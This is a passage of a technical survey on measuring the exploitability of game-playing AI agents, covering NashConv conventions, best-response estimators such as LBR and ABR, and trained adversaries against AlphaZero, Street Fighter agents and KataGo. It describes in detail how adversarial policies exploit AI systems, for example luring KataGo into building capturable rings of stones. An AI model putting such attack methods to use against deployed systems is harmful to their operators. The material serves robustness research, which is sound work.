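The middle expression adds up the winnings of the two best responses. The expression on the right adds up the payoffs of the agent under evaluation, so it has a minus sign. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) gives the version with the responders' winnings, with the correct signs. Their 2020 preprint, *Approximate exploitability*, appears to use the evaluated agent's payoffs but omit the minus sign. Read literally, that formula would give the maniac a NashConv of −1/2, although NashConv can't be negative.

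Researchers also define exploitability in different ways. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) defines it as the sum over both players, which makes it equal to NashConv. *Student of Games* (2021) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) divide that sum by two. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word for a policy's worst-case return, without comparing it with the game value, so even an optimal first player in Kuhn poker has a nonzero score.

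| Convention | The maniac's score |
|---|---|
| Game value minus worst-case payoff, one seat | 5/18 acting first, 4/18 acting second |
| Worst-case payoff alone, one seat | −1/3 acting first, −1/6 acting second |
| Sum over both seats (NashConv) | 1/2 |
| Average over both seats | 1/4 |

The average of 1/4 matches the 0.250 that Murgoci and colleagues report for the maniac's best-response ceiling.

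Payoffs that do not sum to zero require another correction. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, gives a formula for two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to a constant $k$:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{u_1(b_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b_2) - k}{2}$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, then $k = 1$. Suppose the best responses to an agent win 90 per cent of games from one seat and 80 per cent from the other. The agent's exploitability is (0.9 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.35. Without the subtraction, it would be 0.85, and a perfect player's would be 0.5 instead of 0.

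Papers also report results in different units. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) tried to reproduce published poker results and had to convert the figures before comparing them, because the original papers used either NashConv or exploitability, and some gave it in milliblinds per hand (thousandths of the big blind, a standard bet). NashConv is twice exploitability in a two-player game, so a reader who confused the two measures could conclude that one agent was twice as exploitable as another when they were equal.

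NashConv also depends on which policy plays each side. If the rock-paper-scissors victim plays both sides, NashConv is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the victim plays one side and its attacker the other, NashConv is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and most of that comes from the attacker's weakness.

### What ordinary matches miss

A near-perfect opponent does not always expose a weak player. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose uniformly at random, which breaks even on average against every player.

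The same thing can happen in poker. Murgoci and colleagues calculated how an equilibrium player would do against their flawed players. Against the Kuhn maniac, it wins exactly 0 on average over the two seats, while a best response wins 0.25 per hand. The equilibrium player gains nothing because the maniac never does anything that an optimal player would always avoid. An optimal player sometimes bluffs with a jack, but the maniac does so every time, and the equilibrium player does not try to exploit this mistake.

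In Leduc poker, the equilibrium player wins something from each flawed player, but the amount it wins is a poor measure of how much the flawed player could lose to the best possible opponent. The table gives winnings per hand, averaged over both seats.

| Flawed player | Equilibrium player wins | Best response wins | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds 95 per cent of the time | 0.58 | 1.09 | 53% |
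| Always checks or calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 44% |
| Chooses legal actions at random | 0.66 | 2.38 | 28% |
| Bets or raises 95 per cent of the time | 0.37 | 2.37 | 15% |
| Bets early, then usually folds without a pair | 0.22 | 1.95 | 11% |
| Cautious, and bets mainly on strong cards | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |

Against the equilibrium player, the player that almost always bets does better than the one that almost always folds, but against the best possible opponent it loses more than twice as much. The table also gives reason for caution about a best-response fraction reported without a baseline. An attack that won half of the possible winnings from the player that almost always folds would have done no better than sound play that ignores the opponent's habits.

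In a preprint, Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap for an agent trained with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. They matched it against CFR+, a method for computing near-optimal strategies in poker and similar games. In Leduc poker, CFR+ won 0.72 per game, and the A2C agent's NashConv was 4.78. NashConv adds together a best response's winnings from both seats, so a best response would win 4.78/2 = 2.39 per game on average. CFR+ therefore won about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won.

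The random player in the table loses 2.38 to a best response, almost the same as the A2C agent. If the two groups used the same stakes, the trained agent was about as exploitable as a player that chooses legal actions at random. The match result of 0.72 also suggests this, since the equilibrium player wins 0.66 from the random player, but without that comparison it would not show how bad the agent was.

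A later study, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case for attributing A2C's high exploitability to the type of algorithm. A2C is a policy gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the network's action probabilities directly in the direction that increases reward. Many researchers believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information unless they include techniques from game theory. The study compared learning algorithms by exact exploitability in five large games. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms failed to outperform generic policy gradient methods. The A2C result comes from one agent and doesn't show that every agent trained in this general way will be so easy to exploit.

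### Exact measurements and their reach

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had language models write and revise programs that choose moves by searching ahead. They selected the programs by their results in play, without using exploitability. To look for weaknesses this selection could have missed, they then measured exact exploitability, averaged over the players, in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice.

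In Leduc poker, the new search method by itself was less exploitable with 100 simulated games per move than a standard search method was with 1,000. Li and colleagues then tested the components that supply knowledge of each game, including one that estimates the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions.

| Components | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| New search, move suggestions and position evaluation | 0.9074 | 0.4748 |
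| The same, plus the model of hidden information | 1.2074 | 0.5703 |

Adding the model raised exploitability by 33 per cent in Leduc poker and 20 per cent in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues attribute this to deception, since a best-responding opponent can choose actions that cause the model to make wrong inferences. This is plausible, because an opponent can influence an agent that draws inferences from the opponent's actions. A model like this might still help against opponents who are not trying to mislead it.

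Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in some games. According to Timbers and colleagues, they have done so for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, but the no-limit version, with about $10^{160}$, is too large. Choosing games because exploitability is easy to calculate can also favour games that are easy in other respects. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) criticises earlier test games, including those of Rudolph and colleagues, because finding rare rewards in them takes little or no exploration. It introduces longer games in which exploitability is still quick to calculate. For Go and the simulated robots, evaluators have to train an opponent and treat its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability.

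### An agent with one losing line

A chess agent that beats every grandmaster can have the same exploitability as one that resigns at the start of every game. This happens if the strong agent always loses to one particular sequence of moves, which its opponent can play with either colour. The best possible opponent plays that sequence every time, so in the worst case both agents lose every game. The preprint by Timbers and colleagues raises this comparison as an objection to relying on exploitability alone.

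The problem is especially severe for a deterministic agent in a game like chess, because a sequence of moves that beats it once will beat it again. An agent that randomised its moves might avoid that sequence in some games, which would lower its exploitability. In poker, the size of the loss also varies, so exploitability can distinguish agents more finely, but very different agents can still get the same score.

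Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker. A player that always folds loses its one-chip stake every hand, so its exploitability is 1. A strategy produced by stopping CFR+ after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. When the researchers trained an opponent against each, the CFR+ strategy was harder to learn to exploit. Exploitability does not reflect this difficulty because it measures the loss against the best possible opponent, however hard that opponent's strategy is to learn.

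Timbers and colleagues conclude that exploitability and head-to-head results complement each other, and that how much each matters depends on the setting. If attackers have little access to an agent, its ordinary results may matter more. If anyone can practise against a frozen copy, the agent is much less protected by a losing line being rare, since one person can find it and publish it. Either way, the strong chess agent is more useful than the one that resigns, and an evaluation should report enough to show this, for example how much training an attack needs.

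### Games that are not zero-sum

The definitions above assume a zero-sum game. Suppose instead that two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets −9.

When both drivers keep right, neither can gain by switching alone, so NashConv is 0. No pair of policies earns more. But if an attacker takes over one car and steers it to the left, the other driver's payoff falls from 1 to −9. NashConv does not measure this danger because it counts only what a player could gain for itself, and the car that causes the crash also loses 10 points. This could not happen in a zero-sum game, where anything that hurts the victim benefits its opponent.

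The victim could reduce its worst-case loss by choosing a side at random. It would then average −4 whatever the other driver did, but it would crash in half of all ordinary encounters, even with drivers who reliably kept right. Keeping right is a good policy because the victim relies on the other driver to do the same.

Nash equilibrium also provides weaker guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games. *Student of Games* explains that equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks its strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. This can fail in other games. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right.

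The original penalty for draws in Sumo creates a milder version of the same problem. An opponent that only minimises the victim's reward may accept a draw that one maximising its own reward would try to avoid. An evaluator therefore has to state which opponent counts as the worst case.

For cooperative agents, one can still measure the drop from the victim's normal payoff to its lowest possible payoff. For the driver who keeps right, this drop is 10 points. It is the damage a hostile partner could do, and it depends heavily on how much of the partner's behaviour the attacker controls. Unlike exploitability in a zero-sum game, it does not imply that the victim could have played better.

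## Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

To compute an exact best response, a program works backwards from the end of the game. Wherever the responder acts, the program averages each action's result over the cards the victim might hold, weighted by how likely the victim would have been to play this way with them, and keeps the action with the best average. It must cover every decision point, which at a billion per second would take about a day for limit Texas hold'em and about 10¹⁵¹ seconds for the no-limit game. The positions and forces of a simulated robot vary continuously, so there is no finite list of decision points to cover.

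Evaluators instead train an opponent, called an *exploiter*. It may be much weaker than a best response, which limits what evaluators can conclude from its results.

### Any opponent gives a lower bound

No opponent $\pi_\alpha$ can leave the victim with less than a best response does, so

$$\text{expl}(\pi_\nu) \;\geq\; v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

The two sides are equal only if $\pi_\alpha$ is a best response. The earlier rock-paper-scissors attacker wins 0.125 per game, so it gives a lower bound of 0.125 on the victim's exploitability, half the true value. An opponent that always plays scissors loses 0.25 per game and gives a bound of −0.25, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

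The inequality holds no matter how the evaluator obtained the opponent. The opponent can be a neural network, a short script or a human player, as long as it plays legally and sees only what the rules allow a player in its seat to see.

Turning a win rate into a bound on exploitability also requires the value of the game, which sometimes follows from symmetry. If two Go programs play each colour equally often and ties are impossible, each wins half the games under perfect play. If an exploiter wins 90 per cent of its games, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 40 percentage points. A win rate of 40 per cent would not show that the victim is exploitable.

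### What 86 per cent proves about the runner

You Shall Not Pass has no such symmetry, because one player runs and the other blocks. Gleave and colleagues' normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, and their trained adversary stopped it in 86 per cent. Let $w(b, r)$ be the probability that blocker $b$ stops runner $r$. Call the normal blocker $b_0$ and the runner $r_0$. The most that the blocker's side could gain by changing its policy alone is

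$$\max_b w(b, r_0) - w(b_0, r_0) \;\geq\; 0.86 - 0.47 = 0.39$$

This gain would be zero in an equilibrium, so the runner and its normal opponent were not in equilibrium. Their NashConv is at least 0.39, since the runner's own possible gain cannot be negative.

The runner's exploitability is a different quantity. It is $\max_b w(b, r_0) - w^*$, where $w^*$ is the blocker's win rate when both sides play perfectly, and nobody knows $w^*$. The same two results have very different implications depending on its value:

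| If perfect play gives the blocker | The runner's exploitability is at least | The normal blocker's is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 points | 0 |
| 47% | 39 points | 0 |
| 70% | 16 points | 23 points |
| 90% | 0 | 43 points |

In every row the two bounds add up to at least 39 points, so the pair had at least that much weakness between them. The experiment doesn't show how much of it belongs to each agent. In the last row, for example, the runner might be playing perfectly in a game that favours blockers, in which case the adversary is just a better blocker than the normal one.

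More training would not settle whether the runner is exploitable. Proving that it is would require showing that $w^*$ is below 86 per cent, which means finding another runner that no possible blocker stops that often. Training blockers against this second runner would again give only a lower bound on how often the best blocker could stop it. A good runner could probably get past an adversary that never stands up, but $w^*$ depends on the best possible blocker, which may play quite differently.

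### Local best response

Poker researchers met this problem early because they judge their programs by distance from equilibrium. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced *local best response* (LBR) in 2016. As *Approximate exploitability* describes it, LBR needs no training. It uses the victim's known policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, looks a short way ahead, and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, usually by assuming that the players will only check and call for the rest of the hand.

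LBR is fast and takes little code, but its results depend heavily on which bets it may consider. With the victim and the valuation rule held fixed, changing the allowed bets moved LBR's winnings from −867 to 46 milliblinds per hand in one set of experiments, and from 496 to 3763 in another. An evaluator who tried only the worst setting in the first set would have learned nothing about the victim's weaknesses.

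LBR sometimes wins more when it has fewer betting options. Timbers and colleagues call this counter-intuitive in their 2020 preprint, since a player with more options could always make the same choices as one with fewer. A true best response could never gain from losing an option, but LBR can because it uses a crude rule to value positions, and each additional bet is another chance to misjudge one. All of these results are still valid lower bounds on exploitability, so the highest is the one to report.

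### Learning a best response by search

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network that learns to value positions against the particular victim. The preprint calls the method *approximate best response* (ABR), and the 2022 paper calls this version ISMCTS-BR, after the tree search it uses. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator fixes the victim's policy, which turns the game into a single-agent problem.
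2. When the exploiter has to act, the program calculates the probability of each hidden state, such as the victim's cards, from the victim's policy and the play so far. It then draws one at random according to these probabilities.
3. From that state, the program simulates the game. On the exploiter's turns it favours actions that have done well so far, that the network recommends, or that it has seldom tried. On the victim's turns it asks the victim's own policy for a move.
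4. The simulation stops at the end of the game or at a position not yet in the search tree. In the second case, the network estimates the result.
5. After many simulations, each with a fresh draw of the hidden state, the exploiter chooses its move according to how often the search tried each action.
6. The network trains on the finished games, and the process repeats with the improved network.

For a position in which the search tried action $a$ in a share $\hat\pi(a)$ of its simulations, and the game ended with result $z$, training reduces

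$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a) \log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the network's predicted result, $p(a)$ is the probability it gave to action $a$, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The first term improves the prediction, the second makes the network imitate the search, and the third discourages large weights. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains in the same way, but against itself.

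In step 2, ABR weights the hidden states it draws by the victim's policy, which the ordinary version of this search does not do. Suppose a Kuhn poker victim always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in ten. If the exploiter holds the queen and faces a bet, the probability that the victim has the king is 10/11, so calling loses 18/11 ≈ 1.64 chips on average, while folding loses 1. A search that treated the two cards as equally likely would value a call at 0 and wrongly call, however long it ran.

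The search must not use the victim's actual cards. An exploiter that used them could win more than any legal opponent, so its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The search may use the victim's policy, because a best response is by definition the best reply to that policy.

ABR also works with less access. If the victim is slow to query, the evaluator can train a second network to imitate it and use that network during the search. If the victim returns only actions, the evaluator can estimate its action probabilities by querying it repeatedly. A poor imitation makes the exploiter weaker, but the bound stays valid as long as the final score comes from games against the real victim.

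### Accuracy where the truth is known

In small games, ABR's exploiters can be compared with exact best responses. The preprint calculates NashConv with each and reports ABR's figure as a percentage of the exact one. Against a player that chooses at random in Leduc poker, ABR reached 99.6 per cent when it used a table with a separate value for every situation, but 85.9 per cent when it used a neural network. In Liar's Dice, the figures were 97.4 and 94.2 per cent. Against agents trained with A2C, the network version reached 93.3 per cent in Leduc poker and 96.8 per cent in Liar's Dice. The network results matter more for large games, which have too many situations to store in a table.

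Limit Texas hold'em is a harder test with a known answer. The table gives NashConv in big blinds per hand for three very simple players. (The preprint's text refers to no-limit poker at this point, but its caption and its exact values are those of the limit game.)

| Victim | Exact | LBR | ABR, 2020 preprint | ABR, 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (100%) |
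| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 (99%) | 1.61 (69%) | 2.27 (97%) |
| Chooses at random | 8.80 | 5.69 (65%) | 8.71 (98.9%) | 7.96 (90%) |

ABR can underestimate the exploitability of even a very simple victim. It found 69 per cent of what a player that always calls could lose. On the preprint's estimates, this player is only 7 per cent more exploitable than one that always folds, but the true difference is 55 per cent. LBR has the opposite pattern. It does poorly against the random player but almost perfectly against the one that always calls, because its valuation rule happens to describe that player exactly.

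The 2022 version did much better against the calling player and somewhat worse against the random player. No version of either method was the most accurate against both players, so a high score against one victim is weak evidence that the method will do as well against another.

Timbers and colleagues also tested victims whose play depends on the situation. They stopped CFR+, an equilibrium-finding method, after ten iterations, which leaves a sensible but still exploitable strategy. ABR recovered between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the strategy's NashConv in three versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and four small versions of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives pursue a fugitive. These results are good, but the games were small enough to calculate NashConv exactly. In full-sized chess, ABR achieved only 90 per cent of the maximum score against an opponent that moved at random,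 if we assume that a best response would win every game.

In no-limit hold'em, ABR has been tested against a strong program whose exact exploitability is unknown. It won 1259 milliblinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, which is more than the 750 (the average of the two blinds) that a player would lose by folding every hand. LBR had earlier won 522 and 763 from the original Slumbot under two sets of allowed bets. When it had to check or call until the third betting round, it won 4020 and 3763. Timbers and colleagues stress that ABR needs no such poker-specific tuning, which is an advantage in games without decades of research. But if the reconstruction plays like the original, ABR found less than a third of the largest loss that LBR had already demonstrated.

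ABR's generality requires far more computing than LBR needs. Each experiment in the 2022 paper used roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to generate games and 4 older chips to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as in AlphaZero's original training.

### AlphaZero in chess and Go

The two versions of the paper differ most in their attacks on AlphaZero. Both versions used agents that the researchers trained themselves. In both, the exploiter's search predicted the victim's replies using only AlphaZero's network, not its tree search, although the victim searched as usual during play.

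In chess, the preprint reports attacks on several checkpoints, which are copies of the victim saved at different points in training. ABR learned to exploit the copy saved after 50,000 training steps but found no exploit for copies saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues believe that the untrained exploiter never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from, and they do not conclude that these later copies were robust.

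The victim's ordinary results support this caution. With its search switched on, the chess agent could beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at level 5 but not at any higher level. Stockfish at full strength would almost certainly have beaten it, so an off-the-shelf program could have shown that the agent was exploitable even though the opponent trained for that purpose failed to.

The preprint's Go results look much stronger. It reports that ABR learned a highly effective exploit no matter how many simulations AlphaZero ran per move, though ABR took significantly longer to find one when AlphaZero ran more.

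The 2022 paper reports less uniform results for Go. It tests attacks on two agents, both running 800 simulations per move. One, called MSE, learned to value positions from the final results of games, as in the original AlphaZero. The other, TD25, learned to value them from its own estimates 25 steps later.

| | MSE | TD25 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in matches between the two | 23.25% | 76.75% |
| ABR's wins after direct training | about 20% | about 40% |

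TD25 is clearly the stronger player, but it lost to ABR about twice as often as MSE did. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, and that someone who chose between the two based only on match results could deploy the more vulnerable agent.

The danger is real, but these figures do not establish which agent is more vulnerable. Both are below 50 per cent, so if each player had each colour equally often, neither figure is evidence of exploitability. Even informative lower bounds would not show which agent's true exploitability is higher, because the exploiter might just have learned more slowly against MSE.

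In a second experiment in the same paper, Timbers and colleagues first trained ABR against AlphaZero running a single simulation per move, then continued training the same network against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. This curriculum raised ABR's win rate to around 90 per cent, so at least one of the direct results was a severe underestimate. If colours were shared equally, a 90 per cent win rate would mean an exploitability of at least 40 points.

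The preprint and the paper probably describe different Go victims, so their results, an effective exploit at every setting in one and win rates of 20 and 40 per cent in the other, do not necessarily conflict. The paper also leaves out the chess attack on AlphaZero, which is the clearest case in which the method failed. Anyone who reads only the published version will miss that failure and see a method that eventually succeeded against its strongest victims.

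### When an attack fails

The chess and Go experiments point to the same cause of failure, which is that the exploiter wins too rarely to learn. If winning is the only reward and an untrained exploiter would beat a strong victim once in a million games, it must play a million games on average before it sees a reward. Until then, nothing distinguishes its better moves from its worse ones. Against a weakened victim, it might win one game in fifty and start learning at once. The curriculum worked by giving the exploiter opponents it could sometimes beat. For chess, the preprint suggests first training the exploiter's network on the agents' self-play games, instead of starting from random weights.

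A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. One exploiter that wins reliably proves that the victim can lose that much, even if later attacks fail. An exploiter that doesn't win may have faced a robust victim, but it may also have trained too briefly, had unsuitable settings, or never received a useful reward, and the win rate alone doesn't show which.

Evaluators can make a failed attack more informative by running the same attack on a victim of similar strength with a known weakness, to see whether it finds that weakness. They can also report whether the exploiter ever won during training. An exploiter that improved steadily and then levelled off at a 30 per cent win rate is better evidence of robustness than one that lost every game. But neither result gives an upper limit on what a better exploiter could achieve.

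An upper limit on exploitability requires an exact best response or a mathematical proof. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) study populations of hundreds or thousands of identical agents, in which each agent is affected by the others only through their overall distribution. They prove that the policies their method generates form an approximate equilibrium, so an agent that deviated alone could gain little. The error in their guarantee shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ agents, so a population a hundred times as large would reduce it to a tenth.

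Such a guarantee holds regardless of how well exploiters are trained, but only under assumptions such as smooth dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit on how quickly errors build up over an episode. Li, Wang and Jin checked the last assumption empirically in their three test environments. Like NashConv, the guarantee covers only what a deviating agent could gain for itself, not the harm it could do to others.

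### Exploiters in a fighting game

Researchers now evaluate agents partly with trained exploiters in games where exploitability can't be computed exactly. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting video games, compares two-player agents by Elo rating, which summarises their results against one another, and by an exploitability test, which trains a new opponent against each agent. Most of its results come from Street Fighter.

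The benchmark covers four training methods. In independent PPO, each player learns for itself. In fictitious self-play, agents train against a mixture of their past opponents. League training keeps a population of agents, some of which are trained to find weaknesses in the others. PSRO repeatedly trains an approximate best response to a mixture of earlier policies and adds it to the collection. Agents trained with league training and PSRO had higher Elo ratings than the others. But opponents trained with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning could exploit agents from all four methods, and so could human players.

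PSRO agents were also exploited, even though their training includes approximate best responses. Each of those responses received only limited training against the policies that existed at that point, so they don't guarantee how well the finished agent will perform against an opponent trained against it later.

A person who consistently beats an agent gives a lower bound on its exploitability, just as a trained network does, and can try plans that random exploration would take a very long time to find. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the benchmark, also examines exploitability separately from the agents' performance against one another.

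### Taking the best of several exploiters

Since every exploiter gives a lower bound, an evaluator with several of them can keep the highest. For exploiters $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$,

$$\text{expl}(\pi_\nu) \;\geq\; v_\nu - \min_{k} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_k)$$

Adding an exploiter can raise this bound but never lower it. In the hold'em results, the best bound for the player that always calls is LBR's 2.31, and the best for the random player is 8.71, from the preprint's version of ABR. Each is 99 per cent of the true value, but none of the three sets of results reaches that level for both victims on its own.

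The gain was large here because the methods fail in different ways. Running one method with several seeds also helps, since one run may find an exploit that another misses, but all the runs share the method's weaknesses. If one run fails for lack of a learning signal, the others probably will too. In chess, five more seeds might have improved the estimate less than a single game against Stockfish.

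If an evaluator trains several exploiters and reports the best test score, that score tends to overstate the chosen exploiter's true win rate. Suppose three exploiters would each win exactly half their games in the long run, and each plays 100 test games. By luck alone, the best of the three will score about 54 per cent on average. If the game value is 50 per cent, the evaluator would report an exploitability of 4 percentage points that the experiment has not established. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best exploiter on one set of games and scoring it on a fresh set.

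Evaluators who use a trained exploiter as the yardstick for other attacks risk the opposite error, overrating those attacks. If they had taken ABR's 1259 milliblinds as the most that Slumbot could lose, LBR's result of 763 would have looked like 61 per cent of the maximum. But LBR won 4020 under its best setting, so 763 is only 19 per cent of the largest known loss, and its share of the true maximum may be lower.

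## What an attack costs: training, search and degree of control

An older, weaker KataGo network won 3,173 of 3,200 games (99.2 per cent) against Latest, the strongest KataGo network when Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments. Latest was choosing moves without any search, which reduces it to roughly the level of a weak professional. The older network searched with 1,600 visits per move. (A visit is one pass through the search tree, usually ending at a position that is new to the search.) This advantage in search was enough to win without an exploit.

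An ordinary player trained for longer can also beat the victim, so a win rate alone doesn't distinguish it from an attacker that has found a weakness. If the attack also took little compute, a weakness is the more likely explanation, though a better training method could also produce a strong player with little compute. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether amateurs could beat their adversaries, and found that amateurs could.

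### Reading win rate against cost

A graph can plot an attacker's win rate against the compute used to train it, with one point for each saved copy of the attacker. The table gives three such points for one of the KataGo adversaries, against a victim searching with 4,096 visits per move. A GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 running for one day.

| Attacker's training | Share of the victim's training | Attacker's win rate |
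|---|---|---|
| 750 GPU-days | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 GPU-days | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 GPU-days | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The 457 GPU-days between the first and second points added 29 percentage points, while the next 1,017 GPU-days added fewer than two. An attacker interested only in this victim could have stopped at 1,206 GPU-days and saved almost half the compute.

However, a curve like this covers only one victim. Towards the end of training, the adversary played against a victim using up to 131,072 visits per move. This late training probably led to wins against victims that search more, but the table doesn't include those wins.

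The ranking of two attacks can also depend on how much compute the attacker has. Suppose one attack wins 60 per cent of its games after 20 GPU-days and never improves, while another wins none before 1,000 GPU-days and 95 per cent after that. The first is stronger from 20 GPU-days up to 1,000, after which the second is. In either case, the measured compute is only an upper bound on what that win rate requires, because someone may find a more efficient method.

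### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo. The first, the pass-adversary, tricks KataGo into passing too early. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result, and trained the second, the cyclic-adversary, against this defended version. The cyclic-adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Both adversaries search with 600 visits per move in these results.

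| Adversary | Training | Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 GPU-days (0.13%) | Undefended | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | 2,223 GPU-days (14%) | Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic | The same | Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | The same | Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | The same | Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
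| Cyclic | The same | Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The pass-adversary has almost the same win rate as the older KataGo network but took far less compute to train. The older network was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, a rival program that KataGo had beaten after 513 GPU-days of training. Training an ordinary player of that standard therefore takes roughly 25 times as much compute as training the pass-adversary.

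By the same comparison, the cyclic-adversary's perfect record against a victim without search is unremarkable, since it took about four times as much compute as the ordinary player. Its results against a searching victim are much harder to explain by playing strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. The adversary had about a seventh of Latest's training and about a seventh of its visits per move. An ordinary player with those resources would probably lose most of its games against Latest.

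The pass-adversary takes little compute, but a victim can defeat it with a small amount of search. Its win rate fell to 15 per cent when the victim, Latest, used 8 visits per move. A version that used more compute to simulate the victim's search as well as its network won 88 per cent of games at 8 visits but only 8 per cent at 16. Neither version could exploit the victim at 32 visits or more.

The measured training effort also depends on what the researchers count. The cyclic-adversary trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2 per cent of the 56.6 million used to train Latest, but it used 14 per cent as much computing because the victim's search made each game require more computation, especially late in training. Counting only games would have made the attack's training effort look about one-eighth as large relative to KataGo's own.

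The computation per visit also varies. Running the victim's network takes about 48 times as much computation as running the adversary's. But the adversary also runs the victim's network during its search, so its 600 visits take far more computation than the size of its own network suggests.

The percentages are estimates, because volunteers supplied much of KataGo's computing and the paper has no full record of it. Wang and colleagues took the 6,730 GPU-days used to reach an earlier stage and scaled that figure up in proportion to the amount of training data, which gave 15,881 GPU-days for Latest. They consider this a lower bound because the later data came from larger networks and deeper searches. If they are right, the adversaries' true shares are at most 0.13 and 14 per cent. The attackers' figures cover only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or the researchers' time.

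Beating KataGo took more compute after its developers added ring-shaped positions to its training. After a further 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against a newer network at 4,096 visits.

### What more search bought the victim

Increasing the undefended victim's search from 4,096 to ten million visits, a factor of more than 2,400, cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 72 per cent. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

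The results don't show how much of this came from the increase from one million to ten million visits. With 50 games at each setting, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 per cent at one million and from 58 to 84 per cent at ten million, so the apparent fall could be due to chance. The victim also ran 1,024 parallel search threads at ten million visits, compared with 10 at one million. More threads make a search faster but usually somewhat weaker for the same number of visits.

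The adversary's win rate can fall as the victim searches more, even if the victim handles the dangerous positions no better. The adversary's search assumes that the victim moves without searching, which becomes less accurate with more search. In one test, an earlier copy of the adversary lost games to a searching victim under this assumption but won every game when it simulated the victim's search exactly. A victim that searches more might also just be less likely to build rings of stones.

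To separate these explanations, a Go expert among the researchers took ten games that the victim had lost to this earlier copy while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which the victim could still have won. Given more search in those positions, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search improved its judgement, at least in positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear.

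Further training let the adversary recover some of this loss. The researchers compared 25 of the earlier copy's wins with 25 wins by the finished adversary against a victim using ten million visits. The average number of moves between the victim's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4, so the victim had to look further ahead to see the trap. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games that a victim with one million visits had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

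Giving the adversary more than 600 ordinary search visits didn't help and may have hurt. But in five of its nine losses to the victim with one million visits, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Simulating some of the victim's search corrected all five mistakes, three of them with only 100 simulated visits at each of the victim's turns. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits per move, a small fraction of the victim's million. The adversary reached its 82 per cent win rate with a model of the victim that took little computation, and it could probably do better with moderately more.

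### Training steps until an attack succeeds

An evaluator can fix the level of success and measure the resources an attack needs to reach it, instead of fixing the resources and comparing win rates. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) does this to test a defence that replaces self-play with training against a population of $n$ opponents, which differ only in their seed. The victim is trained this way in the hope that learning to handle many opponents will make it harder for a new one to exploit.

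Each setting had five victims, trained with different seeds for 25 million time steps each. Three attackers then trained against each victim for up to 50 million steps, using the 2019 attack of Gleave and colleagues, for a total of 15 attackers per setting.

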